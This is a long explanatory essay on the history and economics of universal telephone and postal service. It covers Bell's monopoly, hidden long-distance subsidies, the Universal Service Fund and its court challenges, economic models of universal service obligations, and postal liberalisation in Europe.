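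The federal government took control of the telephone system as a war measure on 31 July 1918 and ran it for about a year under Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General. Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson pushed the industry back towards monopoly by consolidating competing companies, and that historians have blamed Vail too much for the outcome. Competition did shrink around that time, from about 1,450 places with competing exchanges in January 1918, by AT&T's count, to about 1,000 after the war. But the number of cities above 5,000 people with two systems had already fallen from a peak of 483 to 147 by the start of 1918, seven months before Burleson took over. He may have sped up the decline, particularly in small towns, but it began before his tenure.

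A single year of federal control could do little to expand telephone coverage. Unpopular rate increases undermined Burleson's attempt to shift power from the states to Washington, and the government gave the system back to its private owners. Janson and Yoo think that decision shows how hard it is for a government to run an industry that needs constant investment and whose technology keeps changing.

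The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 allowed competing telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways and telephones, approved. Graham, who introduced the bill, thought one system was better for a community than two, "even though it may be at an advanced rate." By passing it, Congress accepted higher prices in exchange for unified service. The law ended the last legal protection for dual service, and Bell soon completed mergers it had negotiated years earlier. In 1924 it bought its main competitor in Kentucky, a deal the two had first discussed in 1910. The Act did nothing to extend service to people without it.

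The Communications Act of 1934 came after competition had ended. It moved federal authority over telephones, telegraphs and radio to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Act contains neither the term "universal service" nor any subsidy for telephones. Later writers found a mandate for universal service in its preamble, which set the aim of making communication service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States." Sam Rayburn, the bill's sponsor in the House, said that it did not change existing law. Federal regulation covered only interstate calls, which made up less than 2% of telephone traffic. From 1935 to 1945 the FCC negotiated lower long-distance prices, which helped people who already had telephones and often called long distance.

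### Three explanations for the spread of the telephone

The table combines figures from Mueller's two accounts. The count of exchanges leaves out the smallest rural ones.

| Year | Telephones per 100 people | Bell and independent exchanges | Cities over 5,000 with two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1895 | 0.4 | 1,739 | 98 |
| 1902 | 2.3 | 6,405 | 449 |
| 1912 | 8.8 | 11,184 | 342 |
| 1920 | 12.7 | 12,294 (1918) | 147 (1918) |

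In 1975, when new long-distance companies threatened its business, AT&T told Congress that regulators and the monopoly had worked together to keep local service cheap, partly by charging long-distance callers more, and so had put a telephone in nearly every home. The strongest evidence for this account is that most of the growth came under the monopoly, after 1920. About 30% of households had a telephone in that year, compared with roughly 80% in 1965 and 87% in 1970. Regulators also stopped companies from abandoning unprofitable places.

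The timing weakens the subsidy part of this explanation. Long-distance callers paid only a small share of local costs until 1965, by which time most households already had a telephone. Mueller attributes the telephone's spread to rising incomes, and compares telephones with television sets, which became nearly universal without regulators making them cheaper. That is plausible, but he does not measure how much income mattered relative to regulation. The case that the monopoly spread telephone service is therefore weakest before 1920 and unsettled after it.

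Mueller attributes the telephone's spread to competition between unconnected networks. The table fits this explanation well for physical reach. The country had about 1,700 exchanges in 1895 and more than 11,000 in 1912, and the number barely grew after that. By 1920 lines or exchanges served almost every settled area. A Bell representative admitted in 1909 that the company had spent ten years building exchanges and lines "that we ought not to have constructed" except to make its service more valuable than its competitor's.

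Evidence from Europe also supports Mueller. Europe had 0.25 telephones per 100 people in 1895, not far below the American figure, but only 0.7 in 1912, when the United States had 8.8. Apart from Sweden, Europe had no significant independent competition. The gap is too large to dismiss, although income may explain part of it, since Americans were richer than most Europeans and the European average includes some much poorer countries.

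American farms fit the explanation less well. In 1920, 39% of farms had a telephone, compared with 30% of all households, whereas in 1895 farms had lagged behind. In Iowa, where independents had 84% of the telephones in 1907, 86% of farms had one. But in Massachusetts and Connecticut, where independents had no more than 3% of the telephones, 52% of farms in each state had one. Mueller found that the independents' share explained about 13% of the variation among states in farm telephones, while the average value of a farm explained 29%. In South Carolina and Louisiana, only 6% of farms had a telephone.

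Telephone growth slowed as competition faded, but it did not collapse. The country added about 0.65 telephones per 100 people each year between 1902 and 1912, and about 0.49 a year, a quarter less, from 1912 to 1920, a period that included World War I. Rural telephone ownership fell in the late 1920s and the 1930s, after competition had ended, but the Great Depression makes it impossible to say how much of the decline was due to monopoly.

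Mueller also makes a narrower claim, that the telephone spread because companies refused to connect their networks, and that competition alone would not have been enough. This is harder to test, because no comparable country let connected companies compete at the time. New York City provides weak evidence against it. Bell kept its monopoly there, but its subscribers more than doubled, from 9,000 to 21,000, in the four years after it introduced charges based on use in 1894, which let small users afford a telephone. Bell may have cut its charges to keep competitors out, in which case the threat of competition was enough to increase the number of subscribers.

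Janson and Yoo argue that universal service began as a policy during the federal takeover, when government officials made the telephone system copy the postal system. They reject the view, which they attribute to Mueller, that AT&T's defenders invented the idea decades later to justify a monopoly. The obvious evidence is that Burleson was in charge of both the country's telephones and delivering mail to the whole country. Janson and Yoo may well be right about where the policy came from.

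It comes too late to explain coverage, though, because by 1918 the exchanges were already in place and the United States had many times as many telephones per person as Europe. The dispute with Mueller is smaller than it first appears. Officials in 1918 could have wanted the telephone to work like the mail, even though the system of subsidies now associated with universal service took shape after 1950.

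### Did wide use cause the monopoly?

The spread of the telephone helped Bell become a monopoly, because a split network becomes more inconvenient as more people join it. Subscribers chose the exchange that already had most of the people they wanted to call. Buffalo's independent company had a local exchange with about a third as many subscribers as Bell's. Its president, Burt Hubbell, installed automatic switching, advertised and offered lower prices, but people still left for Bell. In Jamestown, where Hubbell's exchange was larger than Bell's, people were joining it.

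That tendency favoured one company in each city, but not necessarily Bell. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, an independent company gained a near-monopoly. In Los Angeles, two rival companies had 67,000 and 60,300 telephones in 1916, and both were financially sound. Without interference, the country might have ended up with local monopolies owned by different companies, and perhaps a few lasting rivalries.

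Bell's national dominance also depended on its own choices and on government decisions. It could have connected with its competitors so that all telephone users could call one another. Mueller concludes from Bell's internal letters that it chose not to, so that cities tired of having two systems would accept a merger and the higher prices that came with it. The Justice Department approved the mergers, state commissions refused to license new competitors, and Congress removed the remaining obstacles. Ohio's commission turned away a company that offered lower prices in New Washington, even though the village government supported the company.

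The gains from unification were uneven. In a 1916 survey in Los Angeles, all fifty businessmen questioned said they had trouble reaching people on the other system, compared with two-thirds of the fifty housewives. The survey was tiny, and nobody knows how the student who ran it chose the people, but its results fit what happened in Buffalo. The merger there probably saved money for mid-sized businesses that had been paying for two telephones. The largest users faced much higher bills, and the merger plan abolished the cheap shared lines that half of the business subscribers used. Without a competing network, the company had less reason to offer cheap service.

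Telephones were already widely used before Bell became a monopoly, so the monopoly did not cause that early growth, though it may have helped to complete the spread afterwards. Over the whole period, Americans became able to call far more people but could no longer choose another company. Much of this happened because subscribers had to be on the same network as the people they called. That constraint is weaker for AI assistants, since two people can write to each other with help from different companies' products. It would matter more if assistants began to deal with one another on their users' behalf and a company let its own assistants work only with each other.

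## Who pays for universal service: cross-subsidies and funds

A telephone line to an isolated farmhouse costs far more than one to a city flat, mainly because the wire is longer. If both households are to pay a similar price, the supplier's other customers, its owners or taxpayers have to cover the difference. American regulators chose other customers, and for about thirty years they collected the money through the price of long-distance calls, where hardly anyone could see it. The method worked only while AT&T had no competitors in long distance, so everyone who benefited from it had a reason to defend the monopoly.

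### When one service subsidises another

A cross-subsidy means charging some customers or services more so that others can pay less than the extra cost of serving them. That extra cost is hard to identify because much of a network's cost can't be traced to a single service. In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber proposed a test that avoids this problem. The incremental cost of a service, or group of services, is what the supplier would save by dropping it and keeping everything else. The stand-alone cost is what it would cost to supply that service or group and nothing else. Prices contain no cross-subsidy if every service and every group of services brings in at least its incremental cost and no more than its stand-alone cost.

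Suppose a telephone company spends 60 a year on the wires and exchanges that all calls use. Local service adds 30 and long-distance adds 10, so the whole network costs 100. Local service alone would cost 90, and long-distance alone would cost 70. Local customers should therefore pay between 30 and 90, and long-distance customers between 10 and 70.

| Local pays | Long-distance pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
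| 40 | 60 | No cross-subsidy |
| 30 | 70 | No cross-subsidy, though long-distance pays all the shared cost |
| 20 | 80 | Long-distance subsidises local by 10 |

When the company exactly covers its total cost of 100, one service meets its lower limit exactly when the other meets its upper limit. If long-distance customers pay *D*, local customers pay 100 − *D*. That covers local service's incremental cost of 30 exactly when *D* is no more than 70.

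The second row often strikes people as unfair, and perhaps it is, but long-distance customers would gain nothing by setting up on their own. In the third row they would save 10 by doing so, but the company would then need 90 from local customers, who had been paying 20. The total cost to the country would rise from 100 to 160, because two suppliers would each be paying for 60 of wires and exchanges. A rival can therefore profit by entering a market even when its entry wastes resources.

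### The subsidy hidden in long-distance prices

The Post Office had used the same principle a century earlier. Under an 1851 law it charged three cents for a letter to anywhere in the country, so people writing across town helped pay for letters to remote settlements. Brock and Corbett (2012), in *The Universal Service Program*, trace the telephone version to regulatory decisions in the 1950s. The FCC controlled the price of AT&T's interstate calls, and state commissions controlled local prices. Together they moved part of the cost of the local network onto interstate callers.

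The subsidy then grew as technology made long-distance calls much cheaper to carry. Regulators kept the price of these calls roughly constant and passed the widening profit to local telephone companies, including many that AT&T did not own. The formulas for sharing it especially favoured small rural companies. By 1981 interstate calls made up about 8% of the minutes on local lines, but interstate callers paid about 26% of the lines' fixed costs.

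How much of that was a cross-subsidy is debatable. The wire from a house to the exchange carries both local and interstate calls, so under Faulhaber's test it is a shared cost, and interstate callers could pay a large part of it without subsidising anybody. Many economists instead treat the connection as a separate service, because a household causes that cost by having a telephone, whatever calls it makes. On their view, nearly everything interstate callers paid towards the wire was a subsidy to local subscribers. Interstate callers' share of the wire's cost was about three times their share of its use.

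People paid into the subsidy according to whom they telephoned, regardless of income. A poor family with relatives in another state contributed every time it called them. Brock and Corbett point out that a small telephone company serving a wealthy mountain resort received as much subsidy as one with similar costs and poor customers.

In 1975 a newer company, MCI, started selling a service that avoided the subsidy. A customer made an ordinary local call to an MCI office, MCI carried the call to the distant city over its own network, and a second local call completed it. In the example above, a rival would have to spend 70 to serve long-distance customers alone, but MCI could spend much less because its customers reached it over the local companies' wires for the price of a local call. It could have undercut AT&T even at prices that passed Faulhaber's test, since it avoided most of the shared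 cost as well as the subsidy. AT&T therefore had some basis for saying that MCI was profiting from a price structure that regulators had designed for another purpose.

The FCC first prohibited MCI's service, then allowed a modified version after losing in court. State regulators and the independent telephone companies also opposed competition. The independents had once been Bell's rivals, but by then long-distance revenue covered a substantial part of the small rural companies' operating costs. But the Justice Department sued AT&T under antitrust law, and in 1984 the suit ended with AT&T's long-distance business separated from its local companies.

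This history complicates the idea that serving everyone works against concentrated power. The subsidy gave public officials and small firms a stake in one company's monopoly. They could defend it in good faith because cheap rural service depended on it.

### Charges for connecting a call

Many analysts expected the subsidies to end with the monopoly, and the FCC at first proposed to phase them out. Small telephone companies, state regulators and influential members of Congress objected. The compromise was access charges, per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to the local companies at each end of a call. In 1984 these charges averaged just over 17 cents per minute of conversation, about 57% of the roughly 30 cents that long-distance companies took in.

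To protect this income, the FCC had to treat identical calls differently. A call from a house to a long-distance company's office might use the same equipment as a call to a neighbour, but it carried a far higher charge. The higher charge could last only while local companies controlled the wires. In the late 1980s two new firms, one in Chicago and one in New York, began connecting a few sites with very heavy traffic over their own optical fibre.

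The FCC had foreseen the problem and was already reducing the subsidy to the large local companies while increasing support for small ones. Local prices rose every year from 1984 to 1993, and long-distance prices fell in eight of those ten years. The FCC created Lifeline, a discount on basic service for people with low incomes, so that they would not give up their telephones. The local company gave the discount and recovered the money from the subsidy pool. The programme was small, but for the first time the amount of help depended on what the customer could afford.

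### The Universal Service Fund

Congress rewrote the system in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local service to competition. Section 254 requires every company that carries interstate telecommunications to contribute to universal service on an equitable and nondiscriminatory basis. The FCC used this section to set up the Universal Service Fund, which took in about $7.3 billion in 2007 and now runs at about $8 billion a year. The levy on companies is visible, as are the payments the fund makes to other companies and institutions.

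*Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the fund's four programmes. High Cost pays carriers to serve rural and other expensive areas at prices similar to those in cities. Lifeline usually takes $9.25 off a low-income household's monthly bill. E-Rate reduces the cost of communications for schools and libraries, and Rural Health does the same for hospitals and clinics far from cities.

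In 2007 the High Cost program received 62% of the money, E-Rate 25%, Lifeline 12% and Rural Health 1%. Most of the money went to companies serving expensive areas, and only Lifeline's share went to people because they were poor. High Cost payments kept rural bills down, but Brock and Corbett argue that they also benefited the owners of small rural companies by relieving pressure to control expenses and raising the return on their capital.

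E-Rate shows why politicians like this kind of financing. The Clinton administration wanted to connect schools to the internet but could not get the money through the federal budget. Two senators inserted a vague provision into the 1996 law, and the FCC's chairman persuaded the other commissioners to read it broadly. Telephone customers paid for the resulting programme, which cost about $2 billion a year and did not appear as federal spending.

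The 1996 law left some hidden subsidies in place, although the Fifth Circuit wrote that it eliminated them altogether. The same section forbids long-distance companies to charge rural customers more than urban ones, so where rural calls cost more to carry, some customers still subsidize others through the company's prices.

### A rising rate on a shrinking base

Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the interstate and international revenue it expects carriers to collect from customers (FCC, *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor*, 2026). The result is the percentage of that revenue each carrier must pay. For the last quarter of 2025, projected costs of $2.25 billion and a rate of 38.1% imply about $5.9 billion of revenue subject to the levy.

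| Period | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 5.7% |
| 2010 | 14% |
| January–March 2022 | 25.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 38.1% |
| October–December 2026 | 42.0% |
| January–March 2027 (expected) | 48.3% |

The current 42.0% comes from *Announcements* (2026) by the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), the private non-profit that runs the fund for the FCC. The forecast comes from Neenan (2026), *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*. The rate has risen mainly because interstate voice revenue has shrunk while costs have stayed fairly steady, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Expected to Hit Record 39.3 Percent*. Between 2007 and 2026, the fund grew by about a tenth and the rate nearly quadrupled.

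Most carriers pass the levy on to their customers, so in practice it is a tax on telephone bills. The money they collect this way counts as revenue, so the FCC reduces each carrier's reported revenue before applying the rate, to avoid charging the levy on itself. USAC's *Contribution Factors* gives a reduction of 27.8% and a rate of 38.8% for July to September 2026. A carrier that reported $100 of interstate revenue therefore owed about $28, on about $72 of telephone service.

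Mobile plans rarely price interstate calls separately, so the FCC has had to assume what share of the bill they make up. In 2010 it assumed 37.1%, so a 14% levy added about 5.2% to a mobile bill. Much of the money now pays for broadband, but broadband revenue does not count towards the levy. An elderly customer who makes interstate calls on a landline contributes, while a household that spends far more on fast internet and calls people through apps may contribute little. Each increase in the levy also gives people another reason to stop paying for interstate voice service, which probably further shrinks the revenue it is charged on.

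A broader contribution base would lower the rate. Keith (2026), in *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook*, reports that reform could require AI companies and the operators of large data centres to contribute. They would help pay for other people's internet connections, but this would not oblige them to supply AI to everyone.

### Two court cases about the levy

Consumers' Research, a non-profit advocacy group, challenged the 25.2% rate for early 2022. It argued that the levy was a tax, and that Congress could not let an agency collect a tax without setting a rate or a cap. The full Fifth Circuit agreed that the scheme was unconstitutional, but objected to the combination of Congress handing power to the FCC and the FCC handing work to a private company.

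The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in June 2025 in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, with Justice Kagan writing for the majority. Congress may leave decisions to an agency if it sets out the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. Section 254 requires the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum, and it specifies who may benefit and what kinds of service may qualify. The majority added that a numerical cap would offer little protection, since Congress could set one too high to constrain the agency. It also found that the private company was subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its projections.

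Consumers' Research went back to court to challenge the 38.1% rate for late 2025, this time on statutory grounds. In October 2026 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FCC had broken the Government Corporation Control Act, because Congress had never specifically authorised it to create the company that administers the fund. The panel cancelled the rate for that quarter. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, note that carriers still have to pay, but see no reason why the same argument would fail against later rates. Consumers' Research has already challenged every rate since the Supreme Court's decision.

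On 30 November the FCC asked all the judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the panel's ruling, due to take effect the following week, could disrupt the fund immediately (Neenan, 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*). Long-distance callers could hardly have brought a case like this against the old subsidy, because they did not know its size. The levy has a published rate that customers can dispute, which makes it easier both to hold the FCC to account and to bring down the whole programme.

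### Paying from general taxation

In 2021 Congress tried another method for broadband, giving the Affordable Connectivity Program $14.2 billion from general taxation. This spread the cost across taxpayers, and the funding did not depend on how many people still made interstate calls. The program took up to $30 a month off a low-income household's internet bill, or up to $75 on tribal lands, and households chose among participating providers.

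About 23 million households joined, and the money began to run out. The FCC stopped accepting applications in February 2024, April was the last month of full discounts, and the programme ended on 1 June. Members of both parties backed bills to extend it, but Congress passed none. Some providers offered cheap plans of their own, which they could change or withdraw. The other households had to pay full price, move to a cheaper plan or go without.

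The Universal Service Fund survived the same period because it did not need a new vote in Congress. Congress had permanently required carriers to contribute, and the FCC raises the rate whenever revenue falls. The broadband discount was funded more fairly and offered a larger benefit, but it had no continuing source of income.

### Did the subsidies bring in new subscribers?

Some households that receive a discount subscribe because of it, while others would have paid full price anyway. If the discount costs *s* a year for each recipient, and a fraction *a* of recipients subscribe because of it, the annual cost per additional subscriber is *s* / *a*.

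In 2007, Lifeline gave 6.6 million subscribers outside tribal lands an average of $8.96 a month, or about $108 a year each. If all of them would otherwise have gone without a telephone, the programme spent about $108 a year for each subscriber it added. If only one in ten would have, it spent about $1,080. The total bill and the number of recipients are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to judge whether the programme worked.

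Economists who tested the old long-distance subsidy in 1990 found no causal link between its size and the share of households with a telephone. Other economic variables appeared to determine both. Their results fitted a theory of regulation in which officials direct benefits to groups with political influence, which would also help explain why the subsidy formulas favored small rural companies so heavily.

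In the decade after the breakup, local prices went up every year, yet the share of American households with a telephone rose from about 91% in 1983 to about 94% in 1993. Lifeline began and incomes grew during those years, so the rise does not show that the old subsidy was useless. But cheaper long-distance calls also make a telephone more worth having, so by keeping those calls expensive, regulators may have discouraged some of the households they were trying to reach.

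High Cost payments seem to have had little effect on subscription either. Using a model of telephone costs and demand, Gregory Rosston and Bradley Wimmer estimated in 2000 that ending the payments would reduce subscription by only about half of one percent. Most rural households value a telephone enough to pay more for it, though there may be a few very remote places where almost no one could afford the full price.

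Discounts aimed at poor households have done better. Daniel Ackerberg and colleagues used records from the 2000 census to estimate how low-income households responded to the monthly bill, which Lifeline reduces, and the one-off connection charge, which a related programme called Link Up reduced. Both programmes raised telephone ownership, and Link Up did so at a lower cost per new subscriber. This makes sense because Lifeline, unlike Link Up, also subsidises families that already have a telephone.

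The main evidence on the broadband programme is an FCC survey of participating households from the winter before the programme ended. In the survey, 68% said they had previously had no internet service or only inconsistent service. That is probably an upper limit on the share who subscribed because of the discount, because "inconsistent" includes people who were already paying some of the time, and respondents knew the benefit was in danger. The full discount was $360 a year, so each additional household would cost about $530 a year if all 68% were new subscribers, and $1,080 if only a third of participants were.

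A telephone subsidy can still help a poor household that would have paid for service anyway, because it leaves more money for food or rent. But that is an argument for income support, and cash would provide it at least as well. User counts for any free or discounted service can likewise overstate how many people gained access, because they include people who switched from a service they were already paying for.

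## What universal service obligations do to the market power of established firms

Bell became a monopoly without any legal duty to serve everyone. A firm that has such a duty, and must charge the same price everywhere, has a much better argument for keeping competitors out, because they can take its profitable customers and leave it with the rest.

### One price for city and country

Suppose a company serves 100 city customers, who cost 10 each a year, and 50 rural customers, who cost 40 each. Its total cost is 3,000, so it breaks even by charging each of its 150 customers 20 a year. City customers then pay twice what it would cost to serve them alone, so by Faulhaber's test they are subsidizing rural customers.

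Now a second company opens only in the city, charges 15 and takes all 100 customers there. The incumbent still has to serve the rural customers at 20. It takes in 1,000, spends 2,000 and loses 1,000 a year. If it cut its city price to win customers back, it would have to cut its rural price too. Raising the price to 40 would stop the loss, but rural households would pay twice as much. As with long-distance calls, entry can be profitable even when it wastes resources, because the new company would still make a profit if its costs were 14 per customer.

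The government can ban entry, so that everyone keeps paying 20. The incumbent then controls service for all 150 customers, and the only thing stopping it from charging more is a regulator that relies on it for cost information. City customers cannot switch to another provider, and rural customers have a good reason to defend the monopoly.

Or the government can let competitors in and charge every supplier a levy to cover the loss. A loss of 1,000 spread over 150 customers comes to about 6.70 each, so the entrant pays about 667 and the incumbent about 333. But suppliers will add the levy to their bills, so rural customers will pay about 26.70. Keeping their total bill at 20 requires a levy of 10 per customer, and city customers then pay 20 again unless some firm can serve them for less than 10.

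| Arrangement | Lowest city bill if costs stay at 10 | Rural bill | Who may supply the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on entry | 20 | 20 | The incumbent |
| Levy of 6.70 | 16.70 | 26.70 | Any firm |
| Levy of 10 | 20 | 20 | Any firm |

A levy lets city customers leave the incumbent, but it gives power to the officials who calculate the loss. The incumbent knows its rural costs better than the officials do and profits from overstating those costs. If it persuaded them that each rural customer cost 60, the shortfall would appear to be 2,000 and the levy would double to about 13.30. The entrant's customers would then pay the incumbent for costs it didn't have. The levy probably still leaves the incumbent with less power than a ban does, since rivals can dispute a published rate, as Consumers' Research did with the FCC's.

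### What the economic models predict

Choné, Flochel and Perrot (2002), in *Allocating and funding universal service obligations in a competitive market*, formally compared a rule that bars the entrant from serving high-cost customers with a "pay-or-play" rule, under which it may serve them. Australia was using pay-or-play at the time, according to their working paper, *Allocating and Funding Universal Service Obligations in a Competitive Network Market* (2000). Pay-or-play always gives the better result when the only duty is to cover the whole territory, but not always when the regulator also requires firms to charge all customers the same price. This is probably because a uniform price does not reflect differences in cost, so an entrant chooses customers by the gap between the regulated price and the cost of serving them, even if the established firm could serve them at lower cost.

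Valletti, Hoernig and Barros (2001), in *Universal Service and Entry*, looked more closely at how the two firms compete. Their model has many places with equal numbers of customers, some more expensive to connect than others. Each firm connects places in order of cost, starting with the cheapest, then sets its price. The incumbent is the firm with the larger network. Customers regard the two services as similar but not identical, and calls cost nothing to carry once a line exists. The model has no subsidies, and neither firm can use the other's wires.

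Without regulation, the incumbent charges a low price where it has a rival and a monopoly price where it has none. A duty to cover more places does not alone change those prices, and the incumbent loses money in the extra places.

Requiring a uniform price changes much more. The incumbent has to set one price between the two it would otherwise charge, so customers with a choice of supplier pay more than before and customers without one pay less. The incumbent keeps this price high when the entrant is small and threatens little of its income, but cuts it when the entrant has reached much of its territory. The cut hurts both firms, which gives the entrant a reason to stay small. In the model with linear demand, both firms cover fewer places than they would without regulation, and the entrant earns more while the incumbent earns less.

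Adding a coverage duty to the uniform price makes the incumbent depend even more on places where it has no rival. Although the duty lowers the incumbent's profits in this case, it also makes the incumbent compete less hard, so the entrant expands a little and prices rise everywhere. A price cap set below the incumbent's preferred price avoids this problem, because the incumbent then charges the capped price whatever the entrant does.

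Gautier and Wauthy (2010), in *Price competition under universal service obligations*, found that an incumbent may even give up on the contested markets and charge a monopoly price to the customers it has to itself. To illustrate with their formulas, suppose there are 100 equal markets where entry is free and the service is worth 4 to a customer, minus up to 1 if the brand doesn't suit them. Without an obligation, the entrant goes into every market, both firms charge 1, and each earns 50. With the obligation, the results depend on how many markets the entrant chooses.

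| Markets entered | Incumbent's price | Entrant's price | Incumbent's revenue | Entrant's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 71 | 54 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 180 | 80 |

The entrant does best with 40 markets, and the incumbent more than triples its revenue. Every customer pays at least twice as much as they would without the rule, which was meant to protect them. This is an extreme case, since real obligations exist because some places are expensive to serve, and serving them would use up part of the incumbent's 180. Whether the obligation shields the incumbent therefore depends largely on how much the unprofitable places cost to serve and how easily customers switch brands. The incumbent can benefit from the obligation where few places lose money and switching is easy.

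Applying the uniform pricing rule to the entrant too may weaken competition, even though it sounds fairer. Hoernig found in *Should Uniform Pricing Contraints be Imposed on Entrants?* that it makes separate local monopolies more likely than competition, although requiring the incumbent to cover a large enough area can restore the incentive to compete.

These models treat entry as the firms' decision, but in *Equity justifications for universal service obligations* (Poudou and Roland, 2017), the regulator decides how much of the country to open to a second firm. Keeping competitors out raises the industry's profits, which lets the regulator require wider coverage. The more a regulator dislikes inequality, the less competition it allows. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants both universal service and dispersed power. But it assumes that no subsidies come from outside the industry,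 and the trade-off should ease if taxpayers pay.

### Letters, where governments reserved a market

The post is the longest-running example of a ban on entry. Governments gave one carrier the sole right to deliver most letters, which European law called the reserved area, and expected the profit on easy deliveries to pay for the hard ones. The historian Richard John writes in *History of Universal Service and the Postal Monopoly* that the American founders also wanted the post to circulate information because they thought a republic needed educated citizens. He lists protecting revenue among the monopoly's purposes. The phrase "universal service" did not appear in a postmaster general's annual report until 1990.

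Germany shrank its reserved area in steps. Competitors could carry letters above 200 grams from 1998, above 100 grams from 2003 and above 50 grams from 2006. The monopoly ended in January 2008. The original law would have ended it in 2002, but parliament extended it. Throughout, competitors could carry lighter letters if they offered something better than the standard service, such as same-day delivery.

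Dieke, Junk and Thiele (2011), in *Universal Postal Service and Competition*, examined Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden after competitors had set up their own delivery rounds. The incumbents still carried between 83% and 90% of the letters. Service continued throughout all four countries, and delivery generally became faster. The German, Dutch and Swedish incumbents made a profit without any compensation for the universal service obligation. TNT Post UK, which stood to gain from entering the British market, paid for the study, so its favourable tone should be discounted somewhat, but the market shares and delivery records come largely from regulators and company accounts.

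Large customers gained the most. Prices for bulk mail fell in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands as competitors sought business from banks and advertisers. The price of a single letter rose considerably in the Netherlands and Spain, but fell in real terms in Germany, where regulation required it to.

Sweden abolished its postal monopoly in 1993, so it has the longest record of competition. According to the Swedish regulator PTS's annual report, *Svensk postmarknad 2026* (2026), the incumbent, PostNord, carried 70–75% of traditional letters in 2025 and earned 80–85% of the revenue. The market's concentration index is about 5,900 by volume, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. PostNord's rival Citymail has been gaining about a percentage point of market share a year.

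The geography of competition in Sweden looks much like that in the model by Valletti and colleagues. In 2024 Citymail had 45–50% of the letters in Stockholm but only 5–10% outside the three big cities, according to *Swedish Postal Market 2025* (Hildingsson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). Citymail served just over half of the country's addresses, on about a tenth of its area. PostNord is in practice the only company that will deliver a single letter anywhere in Sweden. Three decades of open entry have given businesses in Stockholm a real choice of carrier but have not given one to households in the far north.

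Online shopping made parcels a growing business, and by 2025 the regulator, PTS, judged that competition was healthy throughout the country. It removed most parcels from PostNord's obligation but kept a duty to serve groups such as elderly and disabled people. PostNord appealed, asking for compensation for the remaining duties. The newspaper distributor Early Bird also appealed, citing the effect on competition. PTS has since asked the European Commission not to require governments to appoint a supplier where competition works well. The Commission plans to overhaul the EU's postal rules in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bonini's *L'UE pronta al riordino dei servizi postali a inizio 2027* (2026).

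The Netherlands had the strongest competitors of the four countries in 2010, but its market later went back to a single main network. In 2019 the government let the incumbent, PostNL, take over its largest rival, Sandd, on condition that its return on postal business stayed below 9%. The cap turned out not to matter, since PostNL lost about €44 million on those activities in 2025, according to IPC's *PostNL reports negative return on postal activities in 2025* (2026). The minister refused to compensate PostNL for the cost of universal service, and the company has gone to court, according to its *Regulatory developments*. Meanwhile, delivery reliability was again well below the legal requirement, according to *Turnover of parcel market went up, turnover of postal market remained stable*, from the Dutch competition authority (ACM).

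Denmark abolished its postal universal service obligation in January 2024. *Two years without the postal USO in Denmark* (2026), a review by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, describes the results. Any company that delivers nationwide must still charge one price across the country, but the government doesn't control the price. The price of PostNord's cheapest letter rose from 12 kroner to 25. Its competitor, DAO, delivered 99% of letters within five days, above the 93% that the old obligation required. PostNord left the letter market at the end of 2025, and DAO became the only nationwide carrier.

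Denmark ended its universal postal service obligation, but a monopoly remained. The former state monopolist was replaced by DAO, a newspaper distributor that could spread the cost of its rounds over papers and parcels. About 95% of Danes over 15 use a public digital mailbox, so there is too little mail left for two networks. The government also lost its bargaining position. It dropped its plan to invite bids for serving small islands, probably because only DAO would have bid, and gave the islands money to arrange their own deliveries.

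### Who gets the subsidy

Subsidies for universal service can protect an incumbent as effectively as a ban on new entrants. Valletti and colleagues point out that if the government promises to cover an incumbent's losses in particular places, the incumbent can afford to price more aggressively and the entrant will enter fewer markets. The OECD found that governments often define universal service obligations in ways that disfavour new technologies, and that these obligations are often used to justify limiting entry.

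The United States has subsidised rural broadband both through a rule that favoured incumbents and through an auction. In 2015 the FCC gave the large local telephone companies first refusal on support for rural areas in their territories. They accepted about $1.5 billion a year for six years to provide connections of 10 megabits per second. In 2018 the FCC auctioned support for places they had turned down, along with some other unserved areas, and the companies that asked for the least money won. The FCC had been prepared to pay about $5 billion over ten years, but 103 bidders agreed to serve more than 700,000 homes and businesses for about $1.5 billion, nearly all at 25 megabits or more. Some of that saving may only reflect an FCC estimate that was too high, but an offer made only to the incumbents would not have revealed that.

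Chile had used the same method for rural payphones in the 1990s. Subsidies of about $22 million brought telephones to some 6,000 places with about 2.2 million inhabitants, and several bidders asked for no subsidy. The share of Chileans without access to a telephone fell from 15% to about 1%.

Low bids can also come from companies that cannot deliver. In a larger American auction in 2020, bidders won about $9.2 billion, but in 2022 the FCC rejected two of the biggest winners, LTD Broadband and Starlink, because it doubted they could keep their promises. Auctions also affect competition in other markets. *Entry auctions and strategic behavior under cross-market price constraints* (Anton, Vander Weide and Vettas, 2002) models firms that bid to serve an unprofitable rural area while competing in a profitable city. If the rules tie the two prices together, the winner must consider its rural customers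 whenever it sets a price in the city.

### Mobile telephones

Mobile networks reached most of the world's poor without the cross-subsidies that had paid for fixed lines. In much of Africa the state telephone company had a monopoly, a long waiting list and few lines outside the capital. Governments then licensed several mobile operators, which sold prepaid credit in small amounts, and within a few years there were more mobile subscribers than fixed lines. The economist Scott Wallsten studied 30 African and Latin American countries between 1984 and 1997 and found that competition from mobile operators was associated with more telephones per person and cheaper calls. He found few benefits from privatising the old monopoly without competition.

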